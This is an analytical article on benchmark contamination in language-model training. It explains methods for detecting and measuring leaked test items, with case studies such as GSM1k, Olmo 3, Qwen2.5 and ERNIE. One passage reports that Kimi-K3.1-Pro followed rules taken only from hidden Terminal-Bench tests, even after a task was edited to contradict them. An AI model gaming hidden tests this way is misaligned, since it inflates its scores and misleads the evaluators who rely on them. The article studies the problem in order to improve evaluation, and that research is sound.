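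Reworded test prompts could still pass the filter, because Ichinose and colleagues measured cosine similarity but deleted examples based only on matching characters. They also report no filtered results for MT-Bench, where half the prompts had a match, so the scores on that benchmark remain in doubt.

### Discounting leaked test items

An evaluator who cannot retrain a model can remove the leaked items from the test instead. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* rescored four pretrained models on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for questions that a model could reproduce. The average score fell from 85.2% to 60.9% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from 80.0% to 71.1% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, and by about 3.5 points for each of the other two.

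The 24-point drop can overstate the inflation, because counting every leaked question as wrong is accurate only if ERNIE would have failed them all without the leak. If ERNIE answered all the leaked questions correctly, they make up 24.2% of the test, and it earned 60.9 of the remaining 75.8 points, or 80%. On that assumption, the inflation is about 5 points. This estimate is rough because it treats 20 benchmarks as one test and assumes that the leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Publishing accuracy on the unleaked questions would be more useful than giving no credit for the leaked ones.

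### Training on the near and far parts separately

A developer can train one model on the texts closest to the benchmark and another on an equal amount of more distant text, so that training-set size doesn't affect the comparison. If similarity to the benchmark caused the gain, the first model's score should improve more.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* found that splitting the synthetic text at a cosine similarity of 0.35 made no difference to the GSM8K gain. Qwen2.5-0.5B had written the text without a prompt or any steering towards GSM8K, and then trained on it. The researchers had also removed texts that shared an 8-gram with a test question, and only a small part of what remained was above 0.35. The "near" part may therefore have contained hardly any duplicates.

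The number of duplicates limits how large a difference the experiment could have found. If a model can only memorize particular items, then

largest possible gain = share of test items with a duplicate × (1 − accuracy on those items before training)

If the near texts duplicated 13 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, memorization could add at most one point, and the two learning curves would look alike even if the model memorized every duplicated answer. If they duplicated 200 questions and the model started at 40% accuracy, memorization could add up to nine points. Equal gains are therefore weak evidence against memorization if the near part contains almost no duplicates. A developer should have someone identify and count the duplicates in the near part before training on it.

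The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from training on its own text, less from text by a larger model in the same series, and least from text by a LLaMA model. A LLaMA student trained on its own text did not improve on GSM8K. The researchers infer that training on such text brings out abilities the student already has. If so, dividing the synthetic text by similarity cannot show where those abilities came from. For example, it would not reveal whether Qwen's pretraining data included GSM8K questions or many problems like them.

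A better split would sort the training texts by content and give three models equal amounts. One model would train on texts judged to be duplicates of test items, another on problems of the same type that don't duplicate any test item, and the third on unrelated text. Spiesberger and colleagues came close to this by comparing duplicates with the nearest non-duplicates, but their non-duplicates for MuSR and ZebraLogic were poor imitations of those benchmarks.

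### Testing on a fresh replica

Unlike removal and splitting, testing on a fresh replica of the benchmark requires only the finished model, not its training data. The model answers both the public questions and the new ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the gap between the scores estimates how much the model gains on the public questions specifically.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, the best-known replica of GSM8K. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new problem with that many steps. Other people then solved the drafts without seeing the intended answers. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit, and the researchers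 discarded another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 problems cost about $180,000.

People could barely tell GSM1k, the replica, from GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Models released before GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally hard, because GPT-2, for example, solved less than 1% of either set.

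Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training split. The alternative has eight examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. The table gives the range of drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, in percentage points. A negative number means a model did better on GSM1k.

| Model family | Models | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
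|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.7 to −0.8 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 3.5 |

The largest drop with the standard prompt was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The standard error of one model's gap is up to two points, so a drop of three points could be chance. The pattern within a model family is better evidence. With the standard prompt, all six Phi models and nine of the ten Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved half of the new problems, so a drop does not mean that a model cannot do arithmetic.

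Changing the prompt can make the same model look like one of the most inflated instead of one of the least. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K, probably because it didn't follow the expected answer format, and three points higher on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and six points lower on GSM1k.

The strongest models of 2024 had almost no gap. Either their developers had filtered the data more carefully, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for just one model.

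This finding does not extend to other benchmarks or to later models. GPT-4 did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but much worse on the TruthfulQA retro-holdout than on the public questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two models from 2026 did worse on the altered software tasks than on the originals. Altered tasks are easier to produce than new questions, but they can be ambiguous. For example, if someone changes the ducks question to say that two eggs are cracked, a solver might reasonably leave them out of the sale and score lower because of the wording.

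A gap does not show what caused it either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models with larger gaps tended to assign the questions higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with synthetic feedback on each step of a solution, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions relatively low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data contained a few GSM8K items. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected data similar to the benchmark, or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

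Testing on a replica such as GSM1k can also miss the effect of training data that resembles the original benchmark, GSM8K, because that data may raise both scores equally. If a model scores the same on both, the result supports a claim about its ability to solve grade-school word problems, but a claim about its mathematical reasoning needs a control benchmark.

### Errors that cancel

An average gap near zero can also result from large errors that cancel out. If a replica is two points easier than the benchmark, a model whose benchmark score is inflated by two points will score the same on both.

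Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, document cancellation between individual questions. They study methods that try to suppress memorized answers while a contaminated model is writing. Earlier work had judged such methods by comparing the treated model's average score with that of a clean model. Hou and colleagues compare the two models on each question q:

Δ(q) = r_treated(q) − r_clean(q)

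average gap = |(1/N) Σ Δ(q)|

per-question gap = (1/N) Σ |Δ(q)|

Here r(q) is the probability that a model solves question q, estimated from 50 sampled answers, and N is the number of questions. If the treated model scores 20 points too high on half of the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the average gap is 0 but the per-question gap is 20 points.

Training Llama 2 7B on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions raised its average score to 32 points above the clean version's. A method called LNE-blocking reduced the average gap to 2.1 points, but the per-question gap was still 18.8 points. The model still scored higher than the clean version on some questions, which added 10.4 points to the average, and now scored lower on others, which subtracted 8.4.

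The per-question gap has a weakness of its own when the clean model fails most questions. A method that makes the treated model fail *everything* then matches the clean model on many of them. In the same experiment it would have had a gap of 21.9 points, compared with 37.9 for leaving the contaminated model alone. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight:

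grouped gap = (1/B) Σ (over groups b) (1/N_b) Σ (over q in b) |Δ(q)|

where B is the number of groups that contain any questions and N_b is the number of questions in group b. On this measure, failing everything comes last at 49.0 points. LNE-blocking has a gap of 29.3, hardly better than the 32.6 for no treatment.

The criticism applies to comparisons before and after retraining, but not directly to GSM1k, because a question in one set has no partner in the other. phi-1 had the same total score before and after retraining at the 0.95 setting, but at least ten of the 164 HumanEval problems changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse.

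However, random variation alone makes the per-question gap positive, because absolute differences cannot cancel. When Hou and colleagues compared two batches of answers from the same clean model, the gap was 4.1 points with 50 answers per question and 19.0 with one. Ten changes in 164 problems is 6%, which repeated runs might easily produce. Any report of a per-question gap should include this same-model baseline.

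A leakage check is more informative if it keeps the signs of the accuracy changes and compares test items that have duplicates with items that don't. If there was leakage, deleting the duplicates should lower accuracy more on the first group than on the second. For phi-1 at the 0.95 setting, the change in accuracy was about 12 points worse on matched problems than on unmatched ones. This is the direction expected from leakage, but the standard error is around 10 points if the results are treated as independent.

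### Giving every model the same practice

To correct for unequal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. This nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. They compare the idea to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

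They checked the procedure on an advantage whose cause they knew. Using only older models, they trained a copy of each for one pass through the practice data. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads of 7 and 19 points. When both groups then trained on the practice data, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test. This is good evidence that the procedure removes an advantage due to practice. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher afterwards, so the procedure doesn't simply make all models equal.

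The practice data did not have to resemble the test closely to shrink the newer models' lead. The data used for MMLU came from other multiple-choice tests, and training on it also cut the lead from 12.0 to 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge and from 11.4 to 0.9 on HellaSwag, with both tests in multiple-choice form.

The GSM8K practice data include MetaMath's reworked GSM8K training questions, some of which are probably close to test questions. The comparison between models remains fair because every model trained on the same data, but the adjusted scores may still be inflated and are a poor guide to performance on new problems.

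Equal practice does not remove the advantage a model gains from memorizing leaked test items, and may even increase it, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments. A lead that remains after equal practice could therefore come from greater ability or from leakage. The reported leads are also averages over groups of models, so a small average is weak evidence about any one model.

A developer can adapt the method to judge a single synthetic dataset. After searching for duplicates, the developer trains one copy of the base model on the synthetic data and another on the same amount of ordinary practice material for the task. Both copies then train on the same additional practice material. If the first copy's lead disappears, the synthetic data mostly taught what any practice material would have taught. If the lead remains, a newly written replica of the benchmark can help show whether it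 depends on the public questions.

### Choosing a design

Outsiders who can only query a model have to use a replica. Developers can combine the designs, which is worthwhile because each leaves different explanations open.

| Design | Cost | Access needed | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the overlap and retrain | One fine-tuning run per filter, plus one with random deletions | Training data and the model before fine-tuning | That the score depended on the examples the filter found | Overlap that the filter missed or that entered during pretraining |
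| Train on near and far parts | Two or three fine-tuning runs and a count of duplicates | Training data and the model before fine-tuning | That the near texts caused the gain, if they contain enough duplicates | Abilities or leaked items already in the model |
| Test on a fresh replica | Writing and checking new questions, about $150 each for GSM1k | Permission to query the model | A large benefit from the particular public questions, if the replica is equally difficult | Shallow generalization to questions of the same type |
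| Give every model the same practice | One fine-tuning run per model and enough task data | The weights of every model compared | That unequal practice explains a lead, if the lead survives | Leaked test items |

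## Cases in which score gains were traced to overlap

Few published cases follow any of these designs fully. More often, researchers find test items in a training set but do not retrain the model without them, or they see a score fall on a changed test but have no access to the training data. The strength of the evidence that overlap caused a gain therefore varies widely.

### Public instruction datasets

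Developers trained several well-known models on CodeAlpaca, which a GPT-3.5 model wrote in 2023. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems in it, or 12.8% of the benchmark. They also found 13 in Evol-Instruct-Code, which has 78,300 examples, and 26 in CodeExercise-Python, which has only 27,000.

Yang and colleagues did not train a model on CodeAlpaca with and without these rewordings, so they did not measure the effect on scores. If a model already solves 36% of the affected tasks, which was CodeLlama 13B's score on HumanEval as a whole, memorizing the rewordings could add at most 12.8% × 64%, or about 8 points. The true figure is probably well below that, because a model is likely to solve tasks such as adding the numbers from 1 to n without having seen them.

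The developers of *Tulu 3* checked a wider range of public datasets before using them. They counted a test item as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lay in 8-grams that it shared with a single training prompt. These are some of the highest rates they found:

| Dataset | Benchmark | Test items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca (programming tasks) | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| Daring-Anteater (mixed instructions) | MATH | 30.7% |
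| NuminaMath-TIR (mathematics problems) | MATH | 18.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (people's conversations with chatbots) | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| | HumanEval | 17.7% |
| | MMLU | 10.3% |
| | GSM8K | 8.9% |
| ShareGPT (people's conversations with ChatGPT) | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |

Evol CodeAlpaca is a separate dataset from CodeAlpaca, with about 110,000 examples. The rates for the chat logs are probably high because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots. A developer who takes prompts from such logs and has a teacher model answer them will bring the test items into the fine-tuning data, even though the teacher wrote every answer from scratch.

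The developers dropped some of these datasets and removed the matching examples from others. The model's average score fell slightly over several rounds of these removals. This is weak evidence of inflation, because the removals also took out ordinary training material. Matton and colleagues provide better evidence for Evol CodeAlpaca. They appear to have used the same 110,000 examples, and they saw a gain on HumanEval but none on LBPP.

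### A generator and a scorer with the same word list

Synthetic data can also inflate a score without containing any test item. Korean dialect corpora exist, but their licences forbid redistribution, and Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, asks how far synthetic data could replace them. Han collected dialect words and endings from the real corpus, wrote rules that substitute them into standard Korean sentences, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the output. The comparison was with the same model fine-tuned on real dialect:

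recovery = (score with synthetic data − score before training) / (score with real data − score before training)

In one test, the model had to write a sentence in the dialect of a given region and was scored on how well the dialect words matched that region. It scored 0.103 before training, 0.593 after training on real data and 0.688 after training on synthetic data. Recovery, the gain from synthetic data divided by the gain from real data, was 0.585/0.491, or 119%, so the synthetic data appeared to work better than the real data.

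The scoring program checked for dialect forms on a list, and the rules could produce every form on that list, including 12,790 for the island of Jeju alone. When Han instead measured how closely the model's sentences resembled human-written ones, recovery was 72%, and no model trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on real data.

Han then withheld a fifth of the forms from the rules, generated new data and trained another model on the same number of examples. The first two rows of the table count only the withheld forms.

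| Recovery on | Rules with all the forms | Rules without a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Use of dialect forms | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Match with the requested region | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Understanding dialect | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region of a sentence | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Resemblance to sentences written by people | 67.9% | 70.2% |

This is some of the best causal evidence in these cases, because Han changed the suspected cause and retrained. However, Han did few training runs, and a third of the source sentences differed between the two datasets. A second sample of restricted data gave nearly the same result, with 8.4% and 28.1% in the first two rows.

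However, the 8.1% is not a reliable estimate of the true recovery. The withheld forms could have appeared in the real dialect training data, but the rules kept them almost entirely out of the synthetic data. This comparison therefore disadvantages synthetic data as much as the original one favored it. The 72% is a more sensible estimate, although comparing each output with a single human sentence penalizes other correct versions.

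Han also left the models alone and changed only the scoring list, using a measure of how much the list and the rules had in common:

coverage of the scoring list = number of scored forms that the rules can produce / number of scored forms

As this share rose from 0 to 1, the median recovery on the use of dialect forms rose from −55% to 85% for the same outputs.

A milder form of overlap occurs when a developer generates training data from a benchmark's specification. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. *Tulu 3* used GPT-4o to write 29,980 instructions covering the 25 types of constraint that IFEval defines. When the 8-billion-parameter model was retrained without this set and the other synthetic sets of the same design, its IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. The average over twelve scores fell by 1.5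 points, and the IFEval drop alone accounts for that. The synthetic data raised the IFEval score, but only a test on other types of constraint could show whether the model had become better at following instructions in general or only at following those 25 types.

### Training on Chatbot Arena prompts

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that many prompts were repeated, even though the daily arrival of new ones should make the test hard to train for. They examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the leaderboard had sent to Cohere's models over several months. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and the share rose to 9% when prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.95 were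 also counted as repeats.

To measure how much access to Arena prompts helps a model, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard, and used GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in the mixture | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
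|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data evidently caused the rise, because the training setup was otherwise identical. Repeated prompts can explain only a small part of it. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had a near-copy in the training data and the model won all of them after training, its win rate would rise by about 7 points (9% × 76.5%), but it actually rose by 26. The rest must come from practice on the same kind of request, or from the answers in the Arena data, which may have better matched the judge's preferences.

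Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU score as a sign that the gain is highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor control for that claim because it tests factual knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model could get much better at answering open-ended requests without improving on it. A set of real requests from another source would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment also doesn't show what any company on the leaderboard trained on. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

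### ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

Olmo 3 Instruct's developers report that it scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning on worked answers, 28.4% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues checked each test puzzle's ten nearest neighbours in the training data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in the reinforcement-learning set. The share was at least 70% among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. They say the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

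The researchers think the last rise, of 4.5 points, was probably due to the copies. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the model without the copies, and the score rose 10.4 points in the previous stage, which had no copies in its data. On a test of 1,000 puzzles, 4.5 points is also only about two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

The Olmo developers publish their models as well as their data, so anyone can check the effect of the copies without retraining a model. If the copies caused the whole rise, accuracy during reinforcement learning should have gone up by about 9 points on the copied puzzles (4.5/0.495) and stayed level on the others. The check would have to compare puzzles of the same size, because the copies are concentrated among the larger, harder ones.

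### Altered tasks and hidden test rules

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to infer overlap from the models' behaviour. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench for this purpose in 2026. It contains altered versions of software tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and two recent models did worse on these than on the originals. A typical change is to require lowercase filenames, with the reference solutions and tests changed to match.

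In the replication reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the altered tasks than on the originals, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 15.8 points lower. With only 89 tasks, the difference between the two drops means little. Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one, which makes the altered-task scores noisier but does not bias them. The drops are consistent with training aimed at DeepSWE, but part of them may be because the altered tasks are harder.

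There is more specific evidence about Kimi-K3.1-Pro on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have written instructions and hidden tests that grade the result. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, of R40 Research, reported that in 23.3% of its attempts the model treated rules found only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi-K3.1-Pro still followed the rule.

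*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. A language model judged whether the output contained a hidden rule that was not in the instructions.

| Setting | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

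One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the range of notes allowed for each of the four voices, exactly as the hidden test checks them, though the task mentions no ranges. The model could have guessed them, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices. The older model's match rate gives a rough estimate of how often guessing or an error by the judge produces a match, and the newer model's rate is much higher.

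It is not known how the model learned the rules. The tests may have been in its training data, or it may have picked up the rules through reinforcement learning on similar tasks. No one has estimated how many points the rules added to the model's score, because the replication counts tasks on which a rule appeared, not tasks the model would have failed without it.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In 2025 several research groups reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The gains appeared on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, and models from other families seldom showed them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the MATH-500 problems were already in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

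They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it wrote the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The sharp fall in scores between the two years of the same competition is hard to explain except by exposure to the older problems, although each year has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only their truncated text.

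To test the reward effect on clean problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. So only the gains from meaningless rewards disappeared on clean problems.

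Random rewards can raise a score at all because of a detail in GRPO, the training method. It limits how far one update can move the probability of a token, by watching the ratio

r = new probability / old probability

and correcting it when it leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, the pushes inside that range cancel out on average, and what remains is an upward correction when r is too low and a downward one when it is too high. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can drift past either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so the corrections balance. For a token at 0.85 the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward correction is left, and the model becomes surer of whatever it was already sure of. On a memorized problem, that is the right answer.

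The bias would help in the same way on any problem that a model can solve confidently, whether or not it has seen the problem. The random arithmetic does not rule this out, because besides being new, its problems have long decimal answers, and the model was much less certain of its steps. New competition problems as easy for Qwen2.5 as those in MATH-500 would make a better control.

Qwen2.5's base models score far lower when a question comes in the official chat format, which they did not learn in pretraining. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original gain only brought it back to the score it already had without that format, and did not reflect better mathematics. The evidence that MATH-500 leaked is strong, but the evidence that the leak explains the whole effect of random rewards is therefore moderate.

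A developer who fine-tunes Qwen2.5 on synthetic problems faces the same difficulty. Even if the synthetic data contain nothing from MATH-500, training on them could raise the score by making the model better at retrieving what it had memorized earlier. Something similar happened with Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models, which regained a faded lead after further training on GSM8K and MBPP.

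### ERNIE and the Anti-Hack score

The most extensive leak in these cases also concerns pretraining. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited GSM8K test questions as well as HumanEval tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows that after the first question in GSM8K's test split, which is about Janet's ducks, the model recited the second and third questions with their worked solutions.

On the paper's Anti-Hack score, which gives no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17% to 68.55%. This takes it from first place among the four models tested to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5.0 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 1.5 and Hy3-preview-Base 1.3. (These figures replace the larger losses given above in the discussion of discounting leaked items.)

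The adjusted score is deliberately low, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The last two columns of this table, worked out from the published figures, separate the questions it reproduced from the others:

| Benchmark | Questions reproduced | Score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
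| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |

ERNIE scored nearly as well on the questions it had not reproduced. If those questions were absent from its training data, its GSM8K score would be inflated by about 5 points rather than 74. However, a model that can reproduce four fifths of a test was probably trained on the rest of it too, and the six remaining HumanEval tasks are too few to support a conclusion. Testing on a newly written set such as GSM1k would give a better estimate of the inflation than either calculation.

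The Anti-Hack score is not a strict lower limit, because leaked questions still earn credit if the model did not reproduce them exactly. For example, HumanEval+ uses the same tasks as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+ by the paper's matching rule, so the adjustment removes little of its HumanEval+ score. The rule can also overstate leakage. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, and all four models reproduced 12% to 15% of it, presumably by completing the pairs. The paper advises against reading those matches as leakage.

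The evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that test items entered ERNIE's training data. The resulting gain could be anywhere from a few points to most of the score on the worst-affected benchmarks.

### What an embedding plot would have exposed

The evidence that leaks raised scores is weakest in the cases where the leaks are clearest. Researchers found copies or rewordings of test items in CodeAlpaca and Olmo 3's data, and got Qwen2.5 and ERNIE to output them, but did not compare any of the models with one trained the same way without the leaked items. The two controlled experiments that varied the training data, on Korean dialect and on Arena prompts, found large score gains that copied test items could not explain. A search for duplicates would have found none in the dialect data.

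Most of the confirmed leaks were found because developers had published their data or model weights. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since it is one of the few models whose data anyone can search.

An embedding plot would have helped in only a few of the cases:

| Case | What a plot of training data and test items would probably have shown |
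|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | Ordinary mixing, with 21 rewordings lost among 20,000 programming tasks |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | Possibly small islands around some HumanEval tasks, if the plot included all 110,000 examples |
| Korean dialect | Nothing suspicious, because the overlap was between the rules and the scoring list |
| Arena prompts | Thorough mixing, which would be correct but would not separate practice from leakage |
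| ZebraLogic in Olmo 3 | A distinct cluster of logic puzzles with the test items inside it |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Qwen2.5 and ERNIE | No plot is possible without the training data |

ZebraLogic is the only one of these cases in which an embedding plot would clearly have helped. Grid puzzles look unlike most other training data, so they would have formed their own cluster, and anyone who read a few of the training examples plotted near the test items would have found identical puzzles. But the plot would only have shown where to look, and a search for exact copies would have found the same puzzles with less work.

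## Reporting an overlap check, and judging a published one

Unlike with Olmo 3, readers cannot search the training data of most models, so they have only the developer's account of an overlap check, which may be one sentence or a small table in an appendix. How much they can learn from that account depends mainly on what the developer counted and whether the developer published any of the matched pairs.

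### What to report

Suppose a developer finds 50 matches among 50,000 training examples and reports an overlap of 0.1%. If each match resembles a different item of a 200-item test, the overlap covers a quarter of the test. If the model would have solved 60% of those 50 items without the matches and solves 95% with them, its score rises by almost nine points. But if all 50 matches are variants of a single item, they cover 0.5% of the test and can add at most half a point. The reported overlap is 0.1% in both cases, and adding 450,000 unrelated examples would reduce it to 0.01% without changing the effect on the score in either case.

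To judge a check, a reader needs:

- the texts compared, including which training sets, which split of the benchmark, and whether the comparison covered questions alone or questions with answers
- the embedding model and its limit on text length
- the cut-off and how the developer chose it
- the number and share of test items with a match, for each benchmark separately
- the closest pairs in full, with a random sample from just below the cut-off, where missed duplicates are likely to be
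- the judge's instructions, and its error rates on pairs that people have labelled
- scores on the matched and unmatched items, before and after fine-tuning

The report needs to include scores from before fine-tuning because matched items are often easier, as they seem to have been for phi-1. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model should also report what is known about leakage into it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that researchers can't assume a public base model is clean.

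A report should mark unknown overlap as unknown, not as zero. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that embed videos, lists the declared overlap of 33 models. The training datasets of seven are not named, so the table marks their overlap as unavailable.

### Auditing a published check

Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Amateur to Master*, describe teaching a small model new subjects from synthetic textbooks. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the books, with exam-style questions and answers, for five subjects in which Llama 3.2 3B trailed its teacher model badly on MMLU. The researchers continued pretraining Llama on this material, mixed with an equal amount of general text. Llama's average accuracy on the five MMLU subjects rose from 41.1% to 44.1%.

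To check for leakage, they found the MMLU item closest to each generated sample. They deleted texts with a similarity above 0.9 and published, for each subject, the percentage of samples at 0.8 or higher. The caption wrongly describes these percentages as shares of *benchmark* samples. MMLU has only 114 econometrics questions, so one question would be 0.88%, nine times the published econometrics figure of 0.0969%. As a share of the 4,125 generated samples, 0.0969% is four samples, and the percentages for the other subjects also convert to whole numbers of samples.

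The last three columns of this table are worked out from the published figures:

| Subject | Published percentage | Matching samples | Largest share of the test they could touch | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometrics | 0.0969% | 4 | 3.5% of 114 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 0.0243% | 1 | 0.4% of 270 | 5 |
| Psychology | 0.2758% | 12 | 2.0% of 612 | 16 |
| Statistics | 0.1428% | 6 | 2.8% of 216 | 5 |
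| Microeconomics | 0.0513% | 2 | 0.8% of 238 | 11 |

(The shares would be slightly higher if one generated sample closely resembled several test questions.)

The overlap still looks small, but the gain is small too. In econometrics and statistics, there are about as many matches as additional correct answers. If each of the 25 matches involved a different question, and the original model did no better on these questions than on the rest of the subject, learning all of them would add 13 or 14 correct answers, a third of the total gain of 41. Their real contribution is probably smaller, because the researchers deleted the closest matches before training. Microeconomics has only two matches, too few to explain its eleven additional correct answers.

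That estimate covers only the overlap the search could find. Neema and colleagues don't name the embedding model or say how they chose 0.8 and 0.9, so readers can't tell which duplicates would fall below the cut-offs. It is also unclear how much of the text they compared. The corpus has 32 million tokens across 20,685 samples, or about 1,500 per sample, but the samples they print are short questions. If they compared only questions, the check missed any answer or textbook passage that gives away a test item.

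The printed pairs are the most useful part of the audit:

| Subject | Similarity | Generated question | Closest MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.987 | Primary difference between classical and operant conditioning | Major difference between the same two |
| Statistics | 0.929 | What a sampling distribution is and how to construct one | What a sampling distribution is |
| Econometrics | 0.846 | Main consequence of omitting a relevant variable from a regression | Which of four detailed statements about such an omission is true |
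| Mathematics | 0.834 | Number of five-person committees from a club of 15, then a harder version with named roles | Number of five-person committees from a group of 15 |
| Microeconomics | 0.831 | The fundamental problem that microeconomics addresses | The primary focus of microeconomics |

The first two pairs are duplicates, and the filter would have removed them. The mathematics pair is also a duplicate, since both questions have the answer 3,003, but its similarity is below 0.9, so it stayed in the training data. It was the only mathematics match at 0.8 or higher, so the filter deleted no mathematics text. The econometrics pair scores higher, but whether it is a duplicate depends on how much detail the generated answer contains. The microeconomics questions probably have different answers (scarcity, and the choices of households and firms). No single similarity cut-off would therefore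 have separated the duplicates from the rest.

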